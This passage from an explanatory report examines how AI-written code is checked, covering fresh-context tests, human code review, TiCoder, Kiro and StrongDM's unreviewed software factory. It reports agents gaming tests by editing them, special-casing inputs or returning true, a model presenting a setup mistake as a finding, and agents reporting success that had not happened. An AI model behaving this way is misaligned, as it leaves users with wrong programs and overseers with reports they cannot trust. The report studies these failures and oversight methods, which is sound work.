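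The easiest remedy is to have the model write the tests in a fresh *context*, without the earlier conversation. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five models and asked the models for tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a fresh context from the task description alone.

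Seeing the code seems to have made the models' tests worse. When a model saw both the description and the code, its tests were hardly better than when it saw only the code. The number of tests and the share of code they ran did not explain the difference. Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults, though Konstantinou and colleagues had deliberately chosen faults that were hard to detect.

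Sion and April tested separating the test writer from the builder, using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on three small services, such as one for booking rooms. The model wrote each service and its own tests. Then a fresh copy of the model wrote tests from the specification alone, and added more after seeing the code. On average, the builder's tests caught 85% of the 46 planted faults, and the fresh copy's caught 95%. Most of the faults were easy enough for both to catch.

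The builder's programs were all correct, so this experiment doesn't show that a fresh context corrects misreadings. The builder had implemented some subtle interactions properly but did not test them. The fresh copy might still help with misreadings, because when it worked from the specification alone, it usually listed questions that the specification left open, including some the researchers had left open on purpose. The builder never raised those questions.

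A few of the extra tests checked for behaviour that the specification didn't require. With those tests included, the combined method would have blocked a correct program in eight of 15 cases, even after Sion and April corrected a fault in their own testing code. A person would have had to sort out those cases.

Tests from GPT-5.5, a different company's model, detected 85% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this task. PBT-Bench also suggests that changing the task can matter more than changing the model. Combining all eight original models and both prompts reliably found 46 more faults than the best single pairing of model and prompt, and 30 of those came from giving the same model the other prompt.

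Telling an agent to use a fresh context may not be enough. In the Zstd experiment, agents almost never followed such an instruction. In another condition, 42 of 160 runs brought in a separate agent to audit the code, and those runs did worse than the others. The agents may have asked for help mainly when they were already struggling, so this is weak evidence against separate audits. Still, the experiment suggests that whoever sets up the process should enforce the separation instead of leaving it to the agent.

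Starting from a fresh context doesn't resolve an ambiguous request, so the properties also need an independent source, which might be a published standard, an older version of the program or a price list. Documentation counts only if it doesn't come from the agent that wrote the code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) accepts that fuzzers and proof checkers evaluate a program independently of the model's expectations, but notes that they can't determine whether the stated property is the right one.

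To check whether an agent's tests follow the specification, *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* suggests changing one expected value in the specification, having the model rewrite only the test, and running that test on the unchanged program. The test should fail. If it passes, it probably isn't checking that value.

Writing the tests before the program prevents them from copying the code, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. Zstd agents told to use test-driven development wrote about twice as many tests and scored below average. This may be because nobody knows which parts of a program will be difficult before writing it. Sion and April's procedure allows for this by letting the verifier add tests after seeing the code, but not change the earlier ones. The tests written from the specification caught most of the faults, and the later tests caught a few the earlier ones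 had missed.

It matters more who decides what the first properties require. Keefer asked a model for a fast program that packs items into as few bins as possible. The model chose a quick method that only comes close to the smallest number and described this choice in the program's documentation. Another agent that took its properties from that documentation would have accepted the program. Keefer wanted an exact answer, and wrote a test that compares the result with a slow but reliable reference. A version that allows for ties might look like this:

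```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(1, 10), max_size=8))
def test_uses_fewest_bins(items):
    assert len(pack(10, items)) == len(slow_pack(10, items))
```

With bins that hold 10 and items of sizes 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3, the quick method puts the two largest items together and then needs three bins. Two bins are enough if each holds one 4 and two 3s, so the test fails.

The test is three lines long, and an agent could easily have written it, but only Keefer knew that "close" was not good enough. Keefer admits that the examples in the talk were easy to specify and that much software is messier. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) likewise concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human. A person also stays involved in Pierce's examples of how AI can help. The coding tool Kiro translates people's informal requirements into tests, and Saketh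 Kasibatla, a researcher in San Diego, is building an environment in which people develop executable specifications with an AI tool.

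## Must a person read code that cannot be fully checked?

Keefer knew that the bin-packing program had to find the exact answer, and could express that requirement in a three-line test. But much of what people know about their own business never gets into a test. When an agent has worked unattended, a person traditionally reads the code before anyone uses it, to catch what the tests miss.

The argument for keeping this habit has four premises:

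1. Unattended work is acceptable only if someone or something catches serious errors at a tolerable cost.
2. A machine check catches only departures from what somebody has stated.
3. In much business software, part of what matters is unstated.
4. Human reading catches a worthwhile share of the errors that machine checks miss.

The four premises show only that it would help for people to read the code that agents write for such software. They seem to show that people must read it, but that conclusion also requires that no less laborious method catches the same errors. Each premise also faces a serious objection.

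### Errors that cost little

Many errors are cheap, and waiting for someone to complain can cost less than looking for them. A rough formula shows when reading is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a change to the code contains an error that the automatic checks miss, r the chance that a reader notices it, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of reading. On average, reading pays for itself when:

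p × r × L > c

Suppose that half an hour of a programmer's time costs £30, that one change in 50 contains such an error, and that a reader notices 30% of them. Reading then saves money only if the average error costs more than £5,000.

The shop's discount shows how much L can vary. If an agent applies the offer to each item separately, a customer with the £45 basket pays £4.50 too much. With 200 such orders, the shop overcharges by £900 a day. If somebody complains on the first afternoon, the loss is far below £5,000 and the shop can refund everyone. If nobody notices for a week, the loss is £6,300, not counting the customers who don't come back.

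The objection is therefore right about a lot of software, and some companies act on it. StrongDM, which sells access-control software, has a rule against people reviewing its agents' code. But the premise concerns *serious* errors, and some of those can't be undone. If a shop leaks a customer's address to strangers, it can't reverse the error as it could by returning money after a mistaken charge.

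The formula also assumes that somebody can estimate L before reading the change, which is easy for a change to a button's colour but harder for a change to the checkout. Errors about unstated requirements are likely to stay hidden longer because they produce no error message. The agents in the Odoo experiment, for example, nearly always reported success.

### AI models as reviewers

A test can only compare a program with what somebody wrote down, but an AI model, which is also a machine, can review code without this limit. A model that reads the delivery planner's code may point out that it ignores opening hours, even though nobody mentioned them, because the model has learned that shops close.

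OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives some idea of how well models do this. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent adds a feature to an existing program and hidden tests grade the result. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

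An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one several times. They could run the tests and read nearby code, which often resolves an ambiguous instruction. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents' route led to 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, in four main ways:

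- Some tests demand details of the code that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct work.
- Some instructions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Some instructions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.
- Some tests check too little of the feature, so an incomplete change passes.

Machines can evidently find many gaps between what people asked for and what a test checks. The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' route produced it for only 4.1%. The agents were weakest at noticing missing checks, the ability that matters most here. Because the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, the audit can't show how many faults both routes missed.

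The premise holds for checks that follow a fixed rule. An AI reviewer can check more, but only using its general knowledge and the available documents. If only the accounts clerk knows that the hospital gets 60 days to pay, the reviewer can't infer that from the code. It may also interpret an ambiguous request the same way as the agent that wrote the program.

### What remains unstated

An optimist might reply that people can state most of what matters once they are asked. The checkers for purchasing and manufacturing work in the later Odoo benchmark took only about 40 hours of experts' time to write. If a firm records each exception when it comes up, the unstated part should also shrink over time.

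The audit of SWE-Bench Pro suggests that writing tests that match the instructions is harder than it sounds. The benchmark was designed for machine grading, yet its instructions and tests disagreed in a large share of the tasks. OpenAI attributes this to basing the tasks on changes to real projects, which contributors and maintainers (the people responsible for a project) had often discussed at length. The written description was only one part of that discussion, and the tests checked one particular change rather than every acceptable solution.

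Grading work by hand can also show how much a stated task leaves out. Epoch AI has been testing whether models can do its own staff's jobs. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to human colleagues.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involve judgement. A score of 65% still counts as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

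One failure would have been hard for an automatic check to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. The program had run without an error and the 22% figure was presumably correct, so a person had to recognise that the empty runs resulted from a mistake in the setup.

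A second round with newer models had a similar outcome. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of automatically scored benchmarks. Models with nearly equal benchmark scores can therefore differ a lot when judged by the people who need the work.

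These tasks involve research and design rather than business software, so they are only indirect evidence of how much an employer leaves unsaid. The boundary is also moving. Before the October round, Epoch AI dropped a task that asked for basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Its staff now partly automate that step.

### What maintainers found in code that passed its tests

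The most direct evidence on what readers add comes from a study of *SWE-bench Verified* that METR published in March 2026. The benchmark consists of 500 problems that users had reported in open-source Python projects. An agent passes if its change to the code satisfies a set of automatic tests. METR wanted to know whether the people who run these projects would accept changes that pass.

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The models ranged from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For its main results, METR sent the maintainers only changes that had passed the tests and counted the others as failures.

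The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and could accept each change or ask for corrections. METR didn't tell them who had written the changes. It told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own past decisions. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as the best score anyone could expect and divided the models' scores by it. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%.

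Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower under the maintainers than under the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

The maintainers chose from three main reasons for a rejection:

- The change didn't solve the problem, or it contained bugs.
- It broke other parts of the program.
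- The code was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

The reasons for failure differed between models. Claude Opus 4's code was accepted only slightly more often than that of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

Some of the rejections directly support the case for reading code, because a maintainer noticed that a change didn't work even though it passed every test. Objections to style support it less. Poorly written code makes later changes harder, but it isn't a serious enough error to stop anyone from leaving an agent unattended.

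The 68% figure also means that the maintainers turned down almost a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. They judged about 85% of all the human-written changes to be at least 80% of the way to acceptance, so roughly half of the ones they turned down must have been that close. Still, verdicts that change from one day to another are noisy, and dividing by 68% corrects the average without showing which rejections were justified. The reviewers also saw the old changes outside their original setting and without the automatic tools they normally use.

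METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of satisfying maintainers, since better instructions might fix many of the problems. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change and resubmit it. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents. METR found signs that the gap was growing, but considered them weak.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about agents at the end of 2026. The gap exists because a project's tests cover only part of what its maintainers care about, and that should stay true for longer.

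### How well reading finds faults

The maintainers in METR's study were experts who knew their projects well, and they reviewed small changes. The human-written changes altered about 17 lines on average. Everyday review often happens under less favourable conditions, and critics doubt that it finds enough faults to justify the effort.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect. Most comments were about style and small improvements. The figure doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch, and a rare comment may still prevent an expensive failure. But it suggests that people who expect review mainly to filter out errors will be disappointed.

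McIntosh and colleagues (2014) compared the number of defects that appeared after release in components of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They estimated that components with low review coverage had up to two additional defects each, and those with low reviewer participation had up to five. Components differ in other ways, so review may not explain the whole difference. Still, reviewers' engagement with a change seems to matter more than their formal approval.

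That distinction has become important now that agents produce so much code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

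Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end about 90% carried a label marking them as AI-written. Review changed just as much:

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

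The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. So reviewers did about as much careful reading as before. The number of pull requests that no person had reviewed rose about ninefold, by a rough calculation from these figures.

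If human reading catches many serious errors, we would expect more of them to get through when people read less code. One sign would be more *reverts*, which are changes that undo an earlier change, but the share of reverts declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings come from business software and are the best evidence against the premise that reading code is worth the effort.

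It isn't decisive, though. He and his colleagues take it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that reverts miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that is hard to maintain. A team that finds a wrong discount will probably correct it with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, and feature pull requests grew 2.1 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones, because they had no access to the company's records of reported problems.

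The revert rate may also have stayed stable because reviewers skipped mostly harmless changes. In that case, the stable rate would reflect their good choices and wouldn't show that reading is useless. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance, so at least some reviewers found something to discuss.

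The decline in review is less clear elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very active accounts may have caused most of it.

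### Passing the tests without doing the task

So far, the errors have been honest ones, in which an agent misunderstood something or a test failed to cover it. An agent may also satisfy a test in a way that has nothing to do with the task. Take the example test from the start, which checks that `[1, 3, 2]` becomes `[1, 2, 3]`. This function passes:

```python
def my_sort(items):
    if items == [1, 3, 2]:
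        return [1, 2, 3]
    return items
```

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents take such shortcuts. It used tasks from existing benchmarks, with the tests altered to contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions fails these tests, so any agent that passes has departed from the instructions to satisfy the tests.

On one set of these impossible tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote special cases for the inputs they had seen. An agent might reasonably treat a contradictory test as a correction to the instructions, so a pass doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive. But whatever the agent intended, the user gets the wrong program and a report that every test has passed. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

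When the researchers hid the tests, the agents almost never passed them. An agent can't edit a test it can't reach or write a special case for an input it hasn't seen. If the tests are visible but read-only, the agent can't edit them but can still write special cases.

Visible tests are weaker even if the agent never looks for a shortcut, because it can keep trying until they pass. Suppose that 40% of its attempts are right, 10% are wrong but pass anyway, and 50% fail. With one attempt per task, 10% of tasks end with a wrong program that passes, and 50% are known to have failed. If the agent tries again after every failure, with the same chances each time, every task eventually passes, but 20% end with a wrong program. The tests are just as good as before, but the pass rate now overstates the share of tasks completed correctly by 20 percentage points instead of 10.

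Hidden tests avoid part of this problem, but they can still be too weak. The best model, for example, scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The score alone doesn't show whether the model guessed unstated requirements correctly or the tests accepted incomplete changes.

Property-based tests make special cases harder to write, because the agent doesn't know which inputs the generator will produce. But an agent that can edit the test can narrow the generator. In the benchmark of planted faults, agents often discarded the inputs that would have exposed a fault, apparently by mistake.

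Reading the code is a good way to catch shortcuts of this kind. Anybody who looks at the function above will wonder why it contains `[1, 3, 2]`. A reviewer can also see that an agent has deleted an assertion or added a filter in much less time than it takes to understand the whole program.

### What the reader has to know

Reviewers notice a strange line of code more easily than a missing one. For example, a delivery planner that ignores shops' opening hours can be short and well organised, with nothing odd in its code. A reviewer who is thinking about distances may approve it without asking whether the shops are open.

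Someone reviewing code also needs to know the requirement. A programmer who reviews the wholesaler's invoicing code without knowing about the hospital will see nothing wrong with the line that sends a demand for payment after 30 days, because it matches the written terms. Reading the code more slowly won't help, and neither will a second programmer with the same information.

METR's maintainers did well partly because they could read the code and also decided what their projects needed. The same people often do both in open-source libraries for programmers, but in a business these are usually different people. The premise that reading catches a worthwhile share of unstated errors is therefore weaker for business software than METR's result suggests.

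The argument justifies reading some code, but not every line of every change. When a change affects payments, permissions or personal data, a single error can do far more harm than the loss of an hour of a programmer's time, and the programmer often knows enough to recognise it. Other errors are too minor to justify the time needed to find them, and some can't be recognised by someone who knows only the code. For example, the clerk would object at once to a demand for payment addressed to the hospital, but probably can't read Python.

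## What people can check instead of reading code

The accounts clerk can't read Python, but would see at once that the sentence "every customer gets a demand for payment after 30 days" is wrong about the hospital. Several methods try to collect judgements like this without asking anyone to read code. Depending on the method, the person sees a requirement, a single example, a trial version, or figures from software already in use.

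### Approving requirements and properties

In Kiro, a programming tool Amazon released in July 2025, an AI agent turns the user's request into written requirements. Each requirement follows a fixed pattern, as in "WHEN a customer confirms an order, THE System SHALL send a receipt". The user can correct the requirements before the agent writes the program.

Kiro also turns requirements into properties. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* uses a traffic-light simulator as an example. The requirement that two directions must never be green at once becomes the property that, for any sequence of operations, at most one direction is green at any time. The agent then writes a Hypothesis test with a generator for sequences of signal changes. If the test fails and the agent can't simply correct the code, the developer decides whether to change the code, the requirement or the test.

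A person who reviews properties in plain English can catch a misreading that the agent has built into both the program and its tests. The shop manager would immediately reject "items at £40 or less never get a discount", the property that matched the item-by-item discount. But the manager might well approve "adding an item never lowers the total", which sounds fair and rules out the offer the shop wanted. The review also can't catch a mistake about returned items if nobody has written a property about them.

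The company believes that property-based tests find bugs more effectively than example tests, but it gives no measurements for Kiro. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* acknowledges that example tests may be better for requirements that depend on outside services. Running the property-based tests is optional by default, so a user can approve a property that is never tested.

People may also approve a precise statement without understanding it. *Little Tricky Logic* and *STL* concern temporal logic, a notation for rules about what happens over time, such as a red light eventually turning green. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that people made errors in all three categories of question it covered, and points out that nothing stops a tool from applying a property that its user has misunderstood. *STL* (2023) found that even experts overestimate how easily people can interpret such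 specifications. Kiro's properties are in English, which is probably easier to understand, but the user then has to trust the agent to translate them correctly into a test and a generator.

### Questions about conflicting readings

Readers usually notice only one meaning of a requirement. Kiro has an optional analysis that looks for other meanings and asks the user to choose. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* gives the example of a platform that must "remove the record" of a property when its owner deletes it. This could mean erasing the record entirely, or hiding it and keeping it for audits.

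The analysis finds such sentences in three steps:

1. A language model translates the requirement into formal logic several times.
2. An automated reasoning program groups the translations that behave identically in every possible situation.
3. If nearly all the translations are in one group, Kiro uses that reading. If they are scattered, it discards them as unreliable. If a few groups dominate, it finds a situation where the two largest disagree and turns this into a question with two possible answers.

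Kiro measures the disagreement as *semantic entropy*. In its simplest form, this is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of translations in group i. Ten translations that all agree give 0, a six-to-four split gives about 0.97, and ten that all differ give about 3.3. The questions come from the middle of this range.

The reasoning program also looks for requirements that contradict each other. One rule might require the shop to fulfil any order for goods in stock, and another might forbid it to fulfil an order that has been cancelled and refunded. Both are sensible, but they conflict when a customer resubmits a cancelled order. A person reading the rules one at a time could easily miss this.

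However, the analysis works only on what the requirements and the model contain. If all ten translations share the same misreading, the entropy is zero and no question appears. A rule that gives every customer 30 days to pay leaves no gap and contradicts nothing, so the analysis produces no question about the hospital. Kiro calls such unwritten knowledge the "dark matter" of requirements and considers it the main area for improvement. Missing knowledge also currently causes false alarms about situations that can't occur, such as cancelling an order before anyone has submitted it.

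The user can hand the questions to another language model, but that excludes the only person who knows the answers. According to Kiro's *Analyze Requirements*, the user can also write a different answer, or dismiss a question if the ambiguity is deliberate.

### TiCoder

TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft and two American universities, looks for disagreement between programs instead of between readings of a requirement. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

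1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several example tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
4. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether the expected output is right.
5. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and repeats the last two steps until it reaches a limit or runs out of tests.
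6. The user receives the remaining candidates, ranked, together with the approved tests.

To choose a test, TiCoder counts the programs that pass it and the programs that fail it, then divides the smaller number by the larger. Suppose the model has written six programs for the shop's discount. Three apply it to each item over £40 and three to the whole basket, but one of the basket programs never lets the total fall below £40 when the list price is above £40.

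| Proposed test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items at £20, £15 and £10 cost £40.50 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Items at £40 and £1 cost £36.90 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| One item at £50 costs £45 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The first test removes half of the candidates whatever the manager answers. If the answer is yes, the second test separates the remaining three. The third test is correct but useless here, because every candidate passes it.

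The manager only has to judge the price of one basket, which is much easier than judging a general rule. But the manager won't be asked about a case that all six programs get wrong in the same way, or that none of them covers. The method also needs many complete candidates, which take a lot of computation to generate for large programs, and Lahiri notes that the results so far come from small, self-contained functions.

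### How well TiCoder's questions helped

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method on 15 people, nine from universities and six from industry. Each person judged programs for three short tasks, such as finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list. For each task, they had to say which of five programs, if any, was correct. Four were faulty programs from GPT-3.5, and the researchers had added a correct one.

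Participants did one task with no help, one in which they judged two proposed tests, and one in which they supplied the expected output of the two tests. On average, they were right 40% of the time without help, 84% when they judged proposed tests, and 64% when they supplied the outputs. The 64% was not significantly different from the result without help. Participants also reported less mental effort with either form of help.

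The improvement from 40% to 84% is large, but each figure comes from at most 15 answers. The researchers had also chosen tests that would remove at least one faulty program, which an everyday user can't count on. In a separate experiment, a simulated user answered questions by consulting a correct solution. Within five questions, the share of first-ranked programs that were correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. This gain is closer to an upper limit, since real users make mistakes.

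One mistake in the study shows that the wording of a question matters. For the list `[1, 2, 4, 6]`, the smallest missing number counting from 0 is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as a proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. After a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program, so users need a way to skip a question when they are unsure.

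### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, whose product manages who can use which of a company's computer systems, went much further. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how a team of three set up a process there in which agents write and test software from specifications. People may not write or review the code.

The team's first tests were too narrow, and the agents took shortcuts. McCarthy writes that `return true` is a great way to pass such tests. In access software, it might look like this:

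```python
def can_open(user, document):
    return True
```

Code that lets anyone open a document will pass a test in which an employee opens it. Agents could also rewrite a test to match the code.

The team therefore replaced many of its tests with *scenarios*, which describe from start to finish what a user is trying to do. For example, a new employee might ask for access to a shared folder, get a manager's approval, and open a file. The team often stores scenarios where the coding agents can't see them. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares this to hiring an outside testing team. People choose the scenarios and look at the results.

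Like any hidden test, a hidden scenario gives less protection if the agents see the results and try again, because each result reveals something about the scenario. People also still have to think of the scenarios. If nobody writes one about a former employee, the process may never test what that person can open.

### A language model as judge

Part of StrongDM's software uses language models, so the same request can produce different acceptable results, some of which an exact comparison would reject. The team instead has a language model judge whether each run through a scenario would probably satisfy the user. The team calls the share of runs that pass this check *satisfaction*.

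This lets people check things that are hard to write as a property, such as whether a message clearly explains why a request was refused. But a single percentage can hide a serious failure. Suppose 50 scenarios each run 20 times. If 49 always succeed and one always fails, satisfaction is 98%. That may be acceptable if the failure is a clumsy message, but not if it lets a former employee open the payroll.

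The percentage also depends on the judge. If the software fails its users in 10% of runs and the judge overlooks half of those failures, the team will see 95% instead of 90%. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that the builder and the judge are likely to have the same blind spots, because both are language models. This is the circularity problem again, and running more scenarios won't solve it. The essay adds that agents working towards a score may find ways to raise it without helping the user, as in the crude example of `return true`.

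The objection is strongest when the judge has to infer what the user wants. A scenario such as "the former employee must not see the file" leaves little to interpret, and ordinary code can check the result. It seems sensible to use a model only for the parts that need judgement, and to have people regularly grade a sample of the same runs. The sample should include runs that the judge accepted, because any failures it missed will be among them.

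### Clones of outside services

StrongDM's product connects to services such as Slack and Google Drive, which limit how many requests a customer can make. The team had agents build working copies of six services and calls the set a "Digital Twin Universe". As Willison understood it, the agents worked from each service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, also required them to work with the most popular official libraries for connecting to each service.

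The clones can run thousands of scenarios an hour and imitate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real service. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* says that the team compares each clone with the live service until it stops finding differences. This is a differential test, so it can miss any behaviour the team doesn't compare. The clone can also become inaccurate if the real service changes later.

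*A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) describes a test setup that uses a clone of Amazon's cloud services. The clone copies the commands but not the delays, or the way the real services slow down or refuse requests when they get too many. A checkout that charges the customer twice after a late reply could pass every test against a clone that always replies immediately.

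### Responsibility, and what has happened since

Stanford Law School also asks who is liable if an access system fails because of an error that no person saw. The liable party could be the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. Customers have no accepted standard for judging a satisfaction score, and the usual contracts disclaim liability in the same words as before.

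This is less new than it may seem, because most companies already ship open-source libraries that none of their staff have read. But somebody has usually read a popular library, and a customer can often find out who maintains it. A vendor that forbids code review should at least be able to name the person who decided that the scenarios were good enough.

There is little public evidence of how well StrongDM's method has worked. Willison saw working demonstrations in October 2025 and was surprised that a team would build security software this way. He also worried about the cost, because McCarthy had suggested that teams spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models. The team published some of its code, which outsiders can inspect. But neither McCarthy nor Willison reports the number of faults or security incidents, or compares the software with reviewed code.

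Ordman (2026), in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*, announced in March that Delinea had bought the company. McCarthy now runs Diffusion, whose software factories are meant for "high-consequence settings", according to a conference profile on Sched. Neither the sale nor McCarthy's new role is evidence that the unreviewed code was good.

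A later post by Navan Chauhan, another member of the original team, describes a more cautious process. In navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), routine work goes through automatically while risky work waits for a person. For a bug fix, the agent has to supply a bundle of evidence:

- the plan
- a run that shows the bug before the change
- the changed code
- a run that shows the bug has gone
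- a note on what remains uncertain

The agent can also report that it should change nothing, for instance because it couldn't reproduce the bug. Chauhan warns that without that option, an agent may invent a bug and then fix it.

An evidence bundle lets a person quickly check that a particular problem is gone, but it provides little information about problems that nobody reported. Chauhan accepts that a check may test the wrong thing, that agents may learn to satisfy the checks instead of the user, and that clones may drift from the real services. People may also stop reading the bundles, which would recreate the problem with code review.

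Delinea and the security-key maker Yubico now advertise a product that ties each critical automated action to a verified human approver. This would help establish who approved a release, but an approver can press a key without understanding what they are approving.

### Trial use and gradual release

Trial use can reveal cases that nobody thought of when writing the requirements and scenarios. For example, a wholesaler could run its new invoicing system alongside the old one for a month, with the new one preparing letters but not sending them. A clerk would look at the letters that differ and could see within seconds what is wrong with one addressed to the hospital, even though the program had passed all its tests.

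A month's trial will miss whatever doesn't happen in that month, such as a change in the tax rate. It also needs the right people, because a programmer who tries the system in the clerk's place will probably send the hospital its letter.

*Gradual release* continues the trial by giving a small share of users the new version, with real consequences. The faulty discount from the previous section overcharges 200 customers a day by £4.50 each. If one overcharged customer in 50 complains, the first complaint comes, on average, with the 50th wrong order, after £225 in overcharges, however many customers have the new version. This takes about six hours with a full release and five days with a 5% release.

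Gradual release limits the damage between the complaint and the fix, but doesn't make errors easier to notice. If the shop needs a day to understand the problem and restore the old version, it overcharges customers by another £900 after a full release but only £45 after a 5% release.

Some errors produce no complaints, because customers seldom object to paying too little. The shop has to *monitor* something, such as the average discount in the old and new versions. It can also keep checking properties in the released program, as Lahiri describes, so that every real order serves as a test. This avoids the problem of unrealistic generators, but it slows the program somewhat and detects an error only after it has happened.

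Restoring the old version, or *rollback*, works well for a wrong price on a screen, but it can't recall a letter to the hospital or make a customer's leaked address private again. It may also fail if the new version has changed the stored data into a form the old one can't read. Gradual release is therefore a poor substitute for checking beforehand when even the first error could be serious.

### Managing the loop

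Someone also has to decide what to do when a check fails. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) distinguishes people "in the loop", who inspect and correct what agents produce, from people "on the loop", who improve the process that produces it. If an agent's code sends the hospital a letter too early, a person in the loop corrects the line of code, while a person on the loop adds the hospital's terms to the specification and writes a test so that every later version must meet them.

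Morris argues that people become a bottleneck when they inspect every line, and that agents write better code when they can check it themselves. He still cares about the code's structure, because agents work faster and get stuck less often in a clean codebase. He argues from experience and reasoning rather than measurements, but his argument fits the evidence that people reviewing code can't keep up.

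The argument is less convincing when Morris extends it to the checks themselves. He suggests giving agents data from live use, letting them recommend improvements to the process, and eventually applying some recommendations automatically. An agent that sees many failures might recommend loosening the test, so a person should keep the final decision on anything that defines what counts as right.

Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, wants people to read code where automatic checks are weak or where later maintenance is at stake. Reading also preserves knowledge of how a program works. Osmani approved a feature for marking favourites because its tests passed, but when it needed a small change a few days later, Osmani couldn't explain how it worked. None of the substitutes described above would have prevented this gap in understanding.

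Checking takes time even when no one reads the code. In Osmani's sample factory for a film website, a search feature that no check rejected took seven minutes. The favourites feature was rejected twice, involved one human decision, and took 56 minutes.

### An invoicing system

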